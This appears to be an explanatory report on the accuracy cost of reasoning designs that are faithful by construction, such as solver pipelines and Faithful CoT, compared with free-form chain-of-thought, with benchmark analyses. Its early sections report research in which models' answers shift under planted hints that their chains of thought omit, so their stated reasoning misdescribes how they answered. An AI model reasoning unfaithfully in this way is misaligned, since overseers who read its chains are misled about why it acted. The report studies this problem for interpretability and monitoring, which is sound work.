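# The accuracy cost of reasoning that is faithful by construction, compared with free-form chain-of-thought

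## What does it mean for an answer to follow from stated steps by construction?

Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before it gives an answer. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the question, any worked examples in the prompt, and everything the model has written so far. In 2022 researchers found that a few worked examples with the steps spelled out made models far better at arithmetic and at questions that take several steps. Chain-of-thought is usually free-form, meaning that nothing forces the answer to follow from the steps. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that turn out well), to write long chains of thought before answering.

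People tend to read a chain of thought as an account of how the model got its answer, and sometimes it is. Some systems are designed to ensure that it is. In the strictest of them, an ordinary computer program works out the answer from the written steps alone. Researchers call such systems faithful by construction. Whether people will use them depends largely on how their accuracy compares with that of a model that reasons freely.

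### Why the steps and the answer can come apart

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) begins with a chain that a model wrote for a school problem. John has 13 Lego sets, sells some at $15 each, buys 8 video games at $20 each and has $5 left. The problem asks how many sets he still has. The chain multiplies 13 by 15 to get $195, multiplies 8 by 20 to get $160, adds 5 to 195 to get $200, and ends with the answer 0, which none of the steps produces. The correct answer is 2, because John needed $165, the price of 11 sets. In an example from an early version of the paper, the steps are sound but the answer contradicts them. Asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it, the model wrote that the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 0.1, and concluded that it could.

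Even a chain without a visible break is little evidence of faithfulness, as Lyu and colleagues point out, because nobody knows the process that the chain is supposed to describe. A user who corrects a mistake in a free-form chain and lets the model answer again may still get a wrong answer, since nothing forces the answer to follow from the corrected step.

Let Q be the question, C the chain and A the answer. In free-form chain-of-thought, the model draws A from a probability distribution p(A | Q, C), which depends on both the question and the chain. This leaves open how much C affects A. At one extreme, C has no effect, and the model would have given the same answer from Q alone.

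Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the question can influence a model's answer without going through its chain of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts for tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. These included patterns in the position of the right answers and answers suggested by a supposed expert. The features shifted the models' answers, and the chains did not mention them.

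In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's chains of thought to see whether its answers changed. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from the AI company Anthropic eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains for each question. In one test, they cut each chain short after successive sentences and had the model answer from what was left. In another, they had a language model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, let the assistant continue from there, and compared the new answer with the original. If the answer stays the same when most of the chain is removed, the model probably reached it without relying on the chain.

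How often the chain changed the answer varied widely by task, from less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions to more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Writing a chain also helped most on AQuA, raising accuracy from 28% to 43%, while on the easiest science set the model scored 96% with or without one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on its chain when it cannot do the task otherwise. But on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain affected the answer more than on any other task except AQuA, and accuracy rose by only one percentage point. They also found that larger and more capable models wrote less faithful chains on most of the tasks, so progress in capability may not make chains more faithful.

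Tests of this kind may overstate how much a model relies on its intermediate steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that a model reading a finished chain mostly follows the answer stated in it, such as a closing "the answer is X", and relies less on the steps, even when they contain a genuine computation. The sample chain that Lanham and colleagues print ends with such a line. Cutting a chain short removes that line along with the steps, so part of the effect they measured may come from losing the stated answer.

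In his own experiment, Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam collection, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed it was right. In 10,276 cases a written hint led the model to switch to the wrong option. A judge model found that the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint: it was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

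The overall figure is uncertain. It was 82.6% with a different classifier, and for DeepSeek-R1 Young found 74.8% where an earlier study had found 39%, a difference he attributes partly to his more explicit hints. The work is a single-author preprint, and Young did not check the judges against human labels. Even at 82.6%, about one in six influenced answers came with a chain that did not mention the influence. The test also detects only the cue that the experimenter planted.

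Some evidence suggests that whether a model uses a planted hint can be largely settled before it writes a word. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarizes a result from Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes applied before any reasoning text existed predicted hint use as well as a language-model monitor did after reading the whole chain.

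### What the construction guarantees

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached the answer. A system is faithful by construction if its last stage computes the answer only from the stated steps. In the notation above, A = S(C), where S is a deterministic solver, a program that always returns the same output for the same input. S does not take the question Q as input, so anything in the question that affects the answer, including a planted hint, must do so through the written steps.

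Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a human reader. The chains in Turpin's experiment could be plausible but were unfaithful. Faithfulness also differs from correctness, because a program with a wrong formula is still the true and complete source of its output. Lyu and colleagues state that their method shows the reasoning behind wrong answers as well as right ones.

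Other authors use "faithful" differently. *Logic-LM* (2023), which presents a similar design for logical reasoning problems, calls the reasoning faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. Lyu and colleagues' sense doesn't need this condition, because the solver's output follows from a bad formulation just as strictly as from a good one. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) defines a system that reasons faithfully as one whose computations mirror the standard definitions of logical validity. Lyu and colleagues' sense is more useful for comparing accuracy, because it separates whether the steps produced the answer from whether the steps were right.

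Three designs go some way towards the guarantee, and they differ a good deal in how far.

| Design | How the answer comes about | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver pipeline | A model writes a program or logical formulas, and an interpreter or solver runs them | The answer is the output of the written program and of nothing else | Whether the program fits the question, whether it runs, and why the model wrote it that way |
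| Factored decomposition | A model splits the question, answers each subquestion in its own context, and then combines the answers | Each subanswer can draw only on what its own context contains | How the model chose the subquestions, reached each subanswer and weighed them at the end |
| Final stage that sees only the written reasoning | A model writes the reasoning, and a separate call gets that text without the question and answers from it | The question affects the answer only through the text | Whether the steps or a stated conclusion decide the answer, and what the final model adds from its own knowledge |

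Factored decomposition splits a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate context. For "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a model might ask when Aristotle lived, when the laptop was invented, and whether the second date falls within his lifetime. The context for "When was the laptop invented?" doesn't mention Aristotle, or a professor's opinion in the original prompt that the answer is yes. In ordinary chain-of-thought, the model sees all of that while it reasons. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* claims only that separate contexts reduce a model's opportunity to use spurious information from the original question without saying so. The design is only partly faithful by construction, because the model that writes the subquestions sees the whole question and can let a bias into their wording. Each subanswer is also ordinary model output,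 produced by a process we can't see, and if a model rather than a program combines the subanswers, it may override them.

If the final stage receives the written reasoning C but not the question Q, the answer A can no longer come directly from Q. However, a language model still reads the reasoning and draws A from p(A | C). If the hypothesis in *The Last Word Often Wins* is right, the model may simply copy the answer from a chain that ends in "the answer is X", and the earlier steps may again have no effect. To prevent this, a designer would have to remove the stated conclusion and make the final stage derive it from the remaining steps. The wording of a chain may also carry information that human readers cannot detect. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing chains. Accuracy stayed similar, which they took as evidence against such hidden information, at least in their 2023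 model.

### A worked example

The solver pipeline gives the strongest guarantee of the three. Lyu and colleagues' Faithful CoT is an example. In one of their sample problems, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, Royce takes 40 minutes more than double that, and the task is to find Royce's time in minutes. A model that reasoned in free text mixed up hours and minutes and wrongly answered 120.

Faithful CoT has two stages. In the translation stage, the model gets a prompt with eight solved examples and writes its solution in the same format. It breaks the problem into numbered subquestions in plain English. For each subquestion, it notes which earlier subquestions the new one depends on and which words of the problem support it, then writes one or more lines of Python underneath. In the problem-solving stage, a Python interpreter runs the code and returns a number, with no further input from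 the model. For the Royce problem, it returned the correct answer, 280 (two hours are 120 minutes, twice that is 240, and 40 more makes 280). The three other prompting methods that Lyu and colleagues tried on the problem all got it wrong.

Python does not check units, so the model had to write the conversion into the program. If the model had left it out, the interpreter would have computed 2 × 2 + 40 and returned 44 without an error, and 44 would have been just as faithful as 280.

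In one such slip, from the early version of the paper, Martin loses 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gains 1.75 if he eats donuts, and the question is how far apart his weight would be after five weeks. The model wrote a program that treated the loss and the gain as two positive amounts and subtracted one from the other, which gives 2.5 pounds instead of 15. Anyone who reads the code can find the faulty line, and correcting it corrects the answer, whereas correcting a faulty step in a free-form chain isn't guaranteed to do so.

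The guarantee covers only the code. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not force the English subquestions to agree with the Python beneath them. They checked the programs for school mathematics against three rules, one of which was that the code may use only the earlier results its subquestion lists, and between 1.0% and 8.9% of the programs broke at least one rule. Someone who reads only the English therefore has no guarantee that it describes how the program reached its answer.

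The guarantee also doesn't cover facts that the model supplies from memory. For example, to decide whether a pear sinks in water, the model writes down 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre as the density of a pear, and the solver compares that number with the density of water whether or not it is right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that small errors in translating a problem into symbols can badly distort the result, and that information lost in the translation can leave the problem with no solution. Lyu and colleagues concede that how the model came to write one program rather than another remains opaque.

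### Why the cost matters

Free-form chain-of-thought already works fairly well without such a guarantee. On Young's figures, most chains influenced by a hint acknowledge it, and a developer may decide that this is good enough if the constrained design gets noticeably more questions wrong. The relevant measure is the accuracy gap, which is the accuracy of the constrained design minus that of free-form chain-of-thought, in percentage points. A negative gap means the constrained design is less accurate. A hospital or a court might accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for steps it can check, but few users would accept a large one.

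In 2023, Lyu and colleagues reported that faithful-by-construction reasoning was more accurate than free-form chain-of-thought on nine of ten benchmarks, and argued that interpretability need not reduce performance. But the models they tested could lose track of hours and minutes in a school problem, so an interpreter could help them a lot. A model that seldom makes arithmetic mistakes gains much less from an interpreter, and it can still write the wrong program.

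## How can the accuracy cost be measured fairly?

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of the faithful method minus that of free-form chain-of-thought, and both numbers depend on many choices the experimenters make. If a solver pipeline gets 93% of a test right and the same model reasoning freely gets 95%, the gap is −2 percentage points, meaning the faithful method gets two fewer questions right in every hundred.

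An accuracy gap can look larger than it is when reported as a relative improvement. *Logic-LM* reports that its pipeline improved on GPT-4's chain-of-thought by an average of 10.44% over five benchmarks. This figure averages relative improvements, so a rise from 35.06% to 43.04% counts as 22.8%. The average gap over the same benchmarks is 4.9 percentage points.

### When the program doesn't run

A model may write a program with a syntax error or a formula with an unbalanced bracket, and then the solver returns no answer. The execution rate, E, is the share of questions for which the program or formulas run without error. Let A be the accuracy on those questions. For the rest, the pipeline needs a fallback, such as guessing or answering in free text, and f is the accuracy of that fallback. Then:

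accuracy = E × A + (1 − E) × f

In a made-up example, the program runs on 95% of questions and gives the right answer on 98% of those. If the pipeline guesses among three options when the program fails to run, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.33, or about 94.8%. If it falls back on free-form reasoning that is right 96% of the time, its accuracy is about 97.9%. Compared with a free-form baseline of 96%, the pipeline is 1.2 points less accurate with guessing and 1.9 points more accurate with the free-form fallback.

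The second figure looks better, but 5% of the answers are no longer guaranteed to follow from the reasoning steps, and users can't tell which unless the system marks them. Random guesses don't follow from any steps either, but they are only a scoring convention that nobody would deploy. A system that kept the guarantee for every answer would have to leave those 5% of questions unanswered, so it would get 93.1% of all questions right and 1.9% wrong.

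Published work handles these failures differently. Logic-LM falls back on chain-of-thought when the solver rejects the formulas. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026), the pipeline got one attempt per question and picked an option at random if it failed. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese logic benchmark, counts unanswered questions as wrong, which amounts to setting f to zero.

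The choice matters most when the execution rate is low. In *Logic-LM*, GPT-4's formulas ran on at least 99% of the questions in three benchmarks of mostly computer-generated problems. They ran on 79.9% of the questions in FOLIO, where experts wrote short stories and conclusions to label as true, false or uncertain, and on only 32.6% in AR-LSAT, which contains analytical puzzles from the American law school admission test. With free-form chain-of-thought, GPT-4 scored 70.6% on FOLIO and 35.1% on AR-LSAT. The table applies the three rules to the published values of E and A. Only the first row gives published results, and the other rows are calculated from E and A.

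| Rule when the formulas fail | FOLIO accuracy | FOLIO gap | AR-LSAT accuracy | AR-LSAT gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form chain-of-thought (as published) | 78.9% | +8.3 | 43.0% | +8.0 |
| Random guess | 70.9% | +0.4 | 33.0% | −2.0 |
| Count as wrong | 64.2% | −6.3 | 19.6% | −15.5 |

On AR-LSAT, the published pipeline took about two-thirds of its answers from free-form chain-of-thought, which was also the baseline. If the fallback gives the same answers as the baseline, the questions on which the formulas failed add nothing to the gap. The gap is then E × (A − c), where E is the share of questions whose formulas ran, and A and c are the solver's and the baseline's accuracy on those questions. For AR-LSAT, A is 60.0% and the gap is 8.0 points, so c must be about 35.5%. The solver did much better than free-form reasoning on the roughly 75 questions it could handle, but it gave no answers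 to compare on the other 156.

Some papers also report A alone, which counts only the answered questions. On AR-LSAT, comparing GPT-4's 60.0% by this measure with its free-form 35.1% suggests a gap of 25 points, three times the published one. This comparison could also mislead because the questions a model manages to formalize may be the easier ones. In these two benchmarks, the baseline did about as well on the questions whose formalizations ran as on the rest, but that won't always be true. A safe comparison scores both designs on the same questions.

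A itself can overstate the pipeline's performance. If the model leaves out a premise, the solver can often prove neither the conclusion nor its negation, so it returns "uncertain". If "uncertain" is the correct label, the answer counts as correct despite the faulty formalization.

### Attempts, examples and tokens

Many pipelines allow more than one attempt at a question. In Logic-LM's optional refinement step, the model uses the solver's error message to rewrite its formulas. With GPT-4, this raised the execution rate on FOLIO from 79.9% to 85.8% and on AR-LSAT from 32.6% to 39.8%. Among questions whose formulas ran, accuracy fell by about a point or less, since an error message can show that a formula is malformed but not that it misstates the problem. Retries extend the faithfulness guarantee to more questions, but they take extra model calls, which the free-form baseline could have used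 to check its own work.

Voting can also distort the comparison. In self-consistency, a model produces many chains for a question and takes the majority answer. This works for both free-form chains and programs, and Lyu and colleagues report results for Faithful CoT with and without it. If an experimenter uses voting for the pipeline but only one chain for the baseline, the gap includes the benefit of voting. Voting also makes the guarantee harder to use, because the answer now follows from a whole set of programs and a count of their answers.

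Wang and colleagues collected the gaps reported for earlier solver pipelines on ProofWriter, a benchmark of rule-based deductions. Logic-LM gained 11.55 points with GPT-4, CLOVER 18.7 with GPT-4o and LINC 26.0 with GPT-4. The systems differ in their base models and in their use of voting and formula checks, so comparing these gains doesn't show which design is better. Wang and colleagues list refinement among Logic-LM's mechanisms, but its 11.55-point gain comes from runs without refinement. In their own experiments, they allowed neither side retries or votes, and they acknowledge that this may understate what a full pipeline can achieve.

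Worked examples in the prompt also affect the comparison. A pipeline usually needs a few to teach the model the required format, while a recent model will reason step by step on request. Wang and colleagues gave their pipeline three examples and the free-form baseline none, then also tested the baseline with examples. This raised the baseline's accuracy on ProofWriter from 98.60% to 99.57% with GPT-5 and lowered it from 98.40% to 97.67% with Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-5, the change turned the pipeline's 0.06-point lead into a 0.91-point deficit.

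Free-form reasoning can also fail to produce an answer because developers cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write. On the main part of HyperLogic, Zhang and colleagues found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without a usable answer in 99 of 585 runs. They counted those runs as wrong, and the model scored 45.6%. Leaving them out would have given a score of about 55%. Raising the cap therefore helps free-form reasoning more than it helps a pipeline that hands the long search to a solver.

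### How many questions are enough

A test is a sample of possible questions, so the accuracy gap would differ somewhat on another sample. The standard error measures this variation. If each design answers its own set of n questions, with accuracies p and q, the standard error of the difference is √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n).

Usually both designs answer the same questions, so only the questions that exactly one design gets right contribute to the accuracy gap. If u is the share of questions that only the constrained design gets right and v is the share that only free-form reasoning gets right, the gap is u − v and its standard error is √((u + v − (u − v)²) / n), where n is the number of questions. The table gives the results in percentage points.

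| Case | 300 questions | 1,200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions, both designs about 70% accurate | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Separate questions, both designs about 90% accurate | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Same questions, one design right and the other wrong on 6% of them | 1.4 | 0.7 |

A gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily be chance. With 300 questions, even a paired comparison can't reliably detect a gap of 2 points, and quadrupling the number of questions only halves the standard error. Logic-LM's gap of 8.0 points on the 231 questions of AR-LSAT has a standard error of 4.5 points by the formula for separate sets of questions. Pairing would probably reduce that error, but calculating the paired error requires each method's result on every question.

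Repeating the runs doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues ran each test three times, and GPT-5's free-form accuracy on 600 ProofWriter questions had a standard deviation of 0.22 points across runs. That variation comes from the model changing its answers to the same questions. The error from the choice of questions is about twice as large, at 0.5 points.

Easy benchmarks may leave little room to measure a difference between methods. Zhang and colleagues tested three leading models of 2026 on 200 questions from each of seven existing logic benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, the best and worst models were at most 3 points apart, and on three of those five every model scored between 97% and 100%. The same three models were 32 points apart on the main part of HyperLogic. If free-form reasoning already scores 99.5% on a benchmark, a solver pipeline can gain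 at most half a point but can lose much more. Its average gain over several such benchmarks will therefore tend towards zero or below, even if the solver would help on harder questions.

### When the answer key is wrong

FOLIO shows how much benchmark errors can distort a measurement, and how easy it is to misread the size of the distortion. Each FOLIO problem comes with reference formulas, the benchmark's own translation of the text into logic. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit that found 42.5% of these formulas incorrect, with corrections shifting measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. If that shift were in answer accuracy, it would be much larger than nearly every gap discussed so far.

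*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) audited by hand the 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set, which consist of 73 stories of about six sentences each and 202 single-sentence conclusions. About 117 entries had a wrong formula. A story counts as wrong if any one of its sentences is wrong, and the auditors estimate that around 82% of the individual sentences could still be right. Some of the mistakes are clerical. In one story the formula spells the name Bonnie in two ways, and a theorem prover would treat the two spellings as two people.

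Brunello and colleagues asked three models to translate sentences into formulas and checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the reference. Correcting the references raised the models' scores by 11 to 23 points. But a solver pipeline doesn't use the reference formulas, and the accuracy gap is measured only on final answers. The relevant figure for the gap is therefore the share of wrong answer labels, which was 8.4%, or 17 of the 202 conclusions.

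Wrong labels of this kind do less damage. If they fall at random, and a system that errs is equally likely to pick either of the two other options, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 1.5e, where e is the share of wrong labels. With e at 8.4%, a true gap of −4 points would appear as −3.5. A system that answered every question correctly would score only about 92%, so the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested on FOLIO, which scored between 84.5% and 86%, may have had less room for improvement than their scores suggest.

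But label problems may not affect both methods equally. For some FOLIO conclusions, Brunello and colleagues had to record background facts that the expected answer depends on but the story omits. A solver that works only from the story would return "uncertain" and be marked wrong, while a model reasoning freely might supply the missing fact from memory. They also flagged 17.8% of the entries as ambiguous. "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" can be read as allowing or forbidding a pet that is both, and a model writing formulas has to commit to one reading. The auditors acknowledge that such judgments are partly subjective and that their counts could change with further checking.

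### What a fair comparison holds fixed

- The model and its reasoning setting.
- The questions, with checked labels, so that the experimenter can compare the two designs question by question.
- The number of attempts, including retries and votes.
- The total number of tokens each design may use, counting failed attempts.
- The effort put into each prompt. The two designs may need different numbers of worked examples, but the experimenter should tune both prompts on questions outside the test.
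- The rule for a missing answer, whether a program crashed or a chain of thought ran out of tokens. If the pipeline falls back on free text, the experimenter should report E, A and f separately, along with the share of answers that kept the guarantee.

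## What did handing the reasoning to a program or solver cost before reasoning models?

On most of the benchmarks that researchers tried between 2022 and 2024, a solver pipeline scored higher than the same model reasoning in free text, sometimes by more than 20 points. But the models of those years often made arithmetic errors and lost track of long deductions, which an interpreter or solver does not do. The figures below are therefore out of date, but they still show which kinds of question gained from a solver and which lost.

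### Faithful CoT on ten benchmarks

Lyu and colleagues ran the broadest of the early tests. Their main model was Codex, which was trained to write code. OpenAI withdrew it in March 2023, during the study, so few people can now repeat the main experiments. Lyu and colleagues compared Faithful CoT with free-form chain-of-thought, standard prompting and least-to-most prompting. In standard prompting, the worked examples show only questions and answers. In least-to-most prompting, the model splits the question into simpler ones in plain English and answers them itself.

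The formal language depended on the task. For school mathematics and questions about dates and sports, Codex wrote Python. For StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that need several facts, it wrote Datalog, a small logic-programming language. For SayCan, where a kitchen robot carries out requests, it wrote the goal in a planning language and a planner worked out the actions. CLUTRR asks how two people in a short story are related. Given that Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, and Dorothy has a son, Vincent, Codex wrote down those two relations, and a small program applied the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson.

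Lyu and colleagues ran each method with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token and produces one chain per question, and with self-consistency, where they took a vote over 40 chains. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Free-form, greedy | Faithful CoT, greedy | Gap | Free-form, 40 votes | Faithful CoT, 40 votes | Gap |
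|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths, up to 8 steps) | 1,319 | 63.3 | 72.3 | +9.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | +2.0 |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 1,000 | 77.3 | 83.4 | +6.1 | 86.8 | 88.8 | +2.0 |
| MultiArith (short maths problems) | 600 | 96.5 | 98.8 | +2.3 | 100.0 | 99.2 | −0.8 |
| ASDiv (short maths problems) | 2,096 | 80.0 | 80.2 | +0.2 | 84.2 | 84.4 | +0.2 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 254 | 42.1 | 47.2 | +5.1 | 52.0 | 61.4 | +9.4 |
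| SayCan (robot planning) | 103 | 86.4 | 89.3 | +2.9 | 89.3 | 94.2 | +4.9 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts) | 2,290 | 72.5 | 63.0 | −9.5 | 79.8 | 65.2 | −14.6 |
| Date Understanding | 359 | 59.9 | 81.6 | +21.7 | 63.8 | 85.5 | +21.7 |
| Sports Understanding | 977 | 98.6 | 99.1 | +0.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | +1.0 |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 1,042 | 48.5 | 58.9 | +10.4 | 45.7 | 71.9 | +26.2 |

Averaged over the ten benchmarks, the gap is +4.9 points with one chain and +5.2 with voting, but results vary widely between benchmarks. The paper's abstract gives a relative gain of 5.5% on questions that need several facts, which combines a gain of 21.7 points on dates with a loss of 9.5 on StrategyQA. Some gaps are also tiny in absolute terms, such as the greedy gain on SayCan, which is three questions out of 103.

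The choice of worked examples had little effect on Faithful CoT's accuracy. It scored between 71.1% and 72.6% on GSM8K across six sets of examples, compared with 63.3% for free-form chain-of-thought.

The pipeline accounts for only part of some gains. On Date Understanding, free-form chain-of-thought scored 59.9%, least-to-most prompting with one chain scored 76.6%, and Faithful CoT scored 81.6%. Splitting the question up in English, with no interpreter and no guarantee of faithfulness, therefore achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. On CLUTRR, the researchers gave the solver a list of kinship rules from earlier work, while the free-form model had to rely on what it had learned about families.

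### Why StrategyQA went the other way

On StrategyQA, Faithful CoT's 63.0% was slightly below the 63.9% that Codex reached with standard prompting, when it wrote no steps at all.

To find out why, Lyu and colleagues took 70 questions that free-form reasoning got right and the pipeline got wrong, and sorted them by the main fault. In 29% of them the Datalog was invalid, for example because Codex declared the same relation twice. In another 24% Codex kept generating subquestions without stopping. For a question about whether potatoes are native to Europe, it placed them in the Andes, the Andes in South America, and so on through the solar system, the universe and a long series of invented "verses", until it reached the length limit. In 17% the subquestions were irrelevant. In 10% Codex produced a wrong fact, such as that Albuquerque is also known as Yootó, which is a name for Santa Fe. In another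 10% the facts were right but the condition Codex built from them was wrong. Some of the remaining errors reversed the answer because Codex wrote "the answer is No only if" where the format called for "Yes only if".

Lyu and colleagues mainly blame the scarcity of Datalog in Codex's training data. They add that including Datalog in the prompt seems to have made the English worse too, since Codex wrote poorer subquestions and recalled facts less reliably. The endless loops also occurred without the Datalog, but much less often. Finally, many of these questions are hard because they require facts that a solver can't supply.

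Invalid programs could plausibly explain most of the loss in the greedy runs. If 29% of all the pipeline's wrong answers came from invalid Datalog, then about 11% of its programs failed, and the rest were right about 71% of the time. If the failed programs were repaired and did as well as the rest, the pipeline would score about 71%, just short of the free-form 72.5%. This estimate is rough because the 29% comes from a selected sample.

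The voting results fit this explanation less well. With 40 programs per question, Codex had 40 chances to write one that ran, yet its accuracy rose only to 65.2%, while voting raised free-form reasoning to 79.8%. Lyu and colleagues expected more training on Datalog to help, and it probably would have, but it would not have fixed the irrelevant subquestions or the wrong facts.

Some of the correct answers also came from flawed reasoning. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to check 100 chains per type of task, all of which had led to the right answer. The workers judged 92% of the mathematics chains fully correct, but only 66.7% of the StrategyQA chains. One program gave the right answer to a question about Alexander the Great and Karachi even though it recorded Afghanistan and India as parts of Pakistan. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so a flawed chain will often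 reach the right one by chance.

### What the interpreter contributed

Lyu and colleagues also tested Codex with the same prompts, programs included, but had it state the final answer itself instead of having an interpreter run the code. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K (from 72.3% to 21.5%), 22.9 points on date questions (from 81.6%), and 19.4 points on CLUTRR.

The 50.8-point gap overstates the interpreter's advantage over free-form reasoning, which was 9.0 points. In the test without the interpreter, Codex wrote lines such as "trees_today = trees_end - trees_begin", which name a quantity without giving its value. It then had to produce the final number in one step, without writing any intermediate results. A free-form chain states each intermediate result ("21 − 15 = 6"), and the model can build on it. Without an interpreter, writing a program is a poor way for a model to do arithmetic,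 and Codex's 21.5% was close to the 19.6% it scored with standard prompting.

On SayCan, by contrast, removing the planner raised accuracy slightly. A SayCan answer is a list of actions, each corresponding to one line of the reasoning, so almost nothing remains to be computed at the end.

Removing the English comments instead of the interpreter made no difference on GSM8K, where bare Python scored 72.8%, but it cut accuracy on CLUTRR from 58.9% to 9.3%. The likely reason is that Codex's training data included a great deal of Python but none of the home-made notation for family relations.

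### Other pipelines of the period

At almost the same time, two teams tried to improve accuracy by having a model write a Python program and letting the interpreter produce the answer. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) called their system PAL, for program-aided language models, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) called theirs Program of Thoughts.

Python suits problems where one calculation follows another, but a logic puzzle often needs a search through possibilities, which is hard to write as a program. Three systems from 2023 therefore had the model describe the problem and left the search to a solver. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), SatLM (Ye and colleagues) turns the problem into a satisfiability problem, a set of constraints that the solver tries to meet all at once, and LINC (Olausson and colleagues) turns it into first-order logic, the standard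 formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". *Logic-LM* picks a formal language to match each benchmark.

| System | What the model writes | What runs it | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | A Python program | Python interpreter | GSM8K, Codex: +6.4 with one chain, +2.4 with voting |
| Program of Thoughts | A Python program | Python interpreter | GSM8K, Codex: +8.5 with one chain, +2.0 with voting |
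| SatLM | Constraints and a query | Z3, a constraint solver | 23% better than program-writing models on GSM8K problems with systems of equations |
| LINC | First-order formulas, several times, with a vote | Prover9, a theorem prover | GPT-4: +26 on ProofWriter, about level on FOLIO |
| *Logic-LM* | Facts and rules, first-order formulas, or constraints | Pyke, Prover9, a constraint package or Z3 | GPT-4: +4.9 on average over five benchmarks, from −15.6 to +12.4 |

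SatLM's figure compares one kind of pipeline with another, so it doesn't directly measure the cost relative to free-form reasoning. The figures for PAL and Program of Thoughts are similar to Lyu and colleagues', which come from the same model and benchmark. Lyu and colleagues also tested a program-only prompt in the style of those two systems on all ten of their benchmarks. It scored within two points of Faithful CoT on six, higher on AQuA, and lower on StrategyQA, Sports Understanding and CLUTRR.

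An example from *Logic-LM* shows what a solver is good at. Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. She has not downloaded "Black Mirror", which is a Netflix show, and the question is whether it is popular. GPT-4 wrote each sentence as a formula, and the prover has to work backwards from the missing download. Karen did not download the show, so she did not binge-watch it, so it is not popular. A chain of thought tends to work forwards from the facts. *Logic-LM* offers this as a reason why chain-of-thought gave GPT-4 little gain on FOLIO and no reliable gain on the law school puzzles, but a large gain on ProofWriter.

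The solver's advantage grew with the length of the deduction. *Logic-LM* reports a lead over free-form reasoning of 7.1% on ProofWriter questions that needed no deduction and 39.4% on questions that needed up to five steps. These are probably relative improvements, like the paper's other headline figures. The formulas are about equally hard to write regardless of the number of steps, since the text of a problem gets no more complicated when the question takes more steps to answer.

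The clearest loss of the period outside StrategyQA was GPT-4's on PrOntoQA, a computer-generated set of deductions about fictional creatures. Free-form reasoning scored 98.8% and the pipeline 83.2%. The formulas ran on every question, so neither broken syntax nor the fallback can explain the gap. In about one case in six, the solver answered a question that GPT-4 had translated wrongly. The paper reports similar errors elsewhere, such as a puzzle in which GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and put two people in the wrong order. With GPT-3.5, the pipeline led on PrOntoQA by 2.0 points, because free-form reasoning scored only 83.0%.

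LINC and *Logic-LM* seem to disagree on FOLIO. With the same model family, LINC reports no gain over chain-of-thought, while *Logic-LM* reports a gain of 8.3 points. *Logic-LM*'s free-form fallback may explain most of the difference, since replacing it with a random guess nearly eliminates the gain.

### Small models that could not write the formulas

Handing the reasoning to a solver requires a model that can write the solver's formal language. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often three open models with 13 billion parameters wrote formulas that a solver could run. Vicuna, a general chat model, did so on 17.0% of ProofWriter questions and 40.8% of PrOntoQA questions. The basic version of CodeLlama, Meta's model for writing code, did so on fewer than one question in 200. A version of CodeLlama trained further to follow instructions reached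 71.3% on ProofWriter and 77.8% on PrOntoQA.

With an execution rate of 17.0%, a pipeline that guessed among three options whenever its formulas failed to run could score at most about 45% on ProofWriter, even if every formula that ran gave the right answer. Vicuna scored 41.5% with free-form reasoning, while guessing alone gives 33.3%. These models were too weak for either design, so we can learn little about how much accuracy is lost to faithfulness by comparing two near-random scores.

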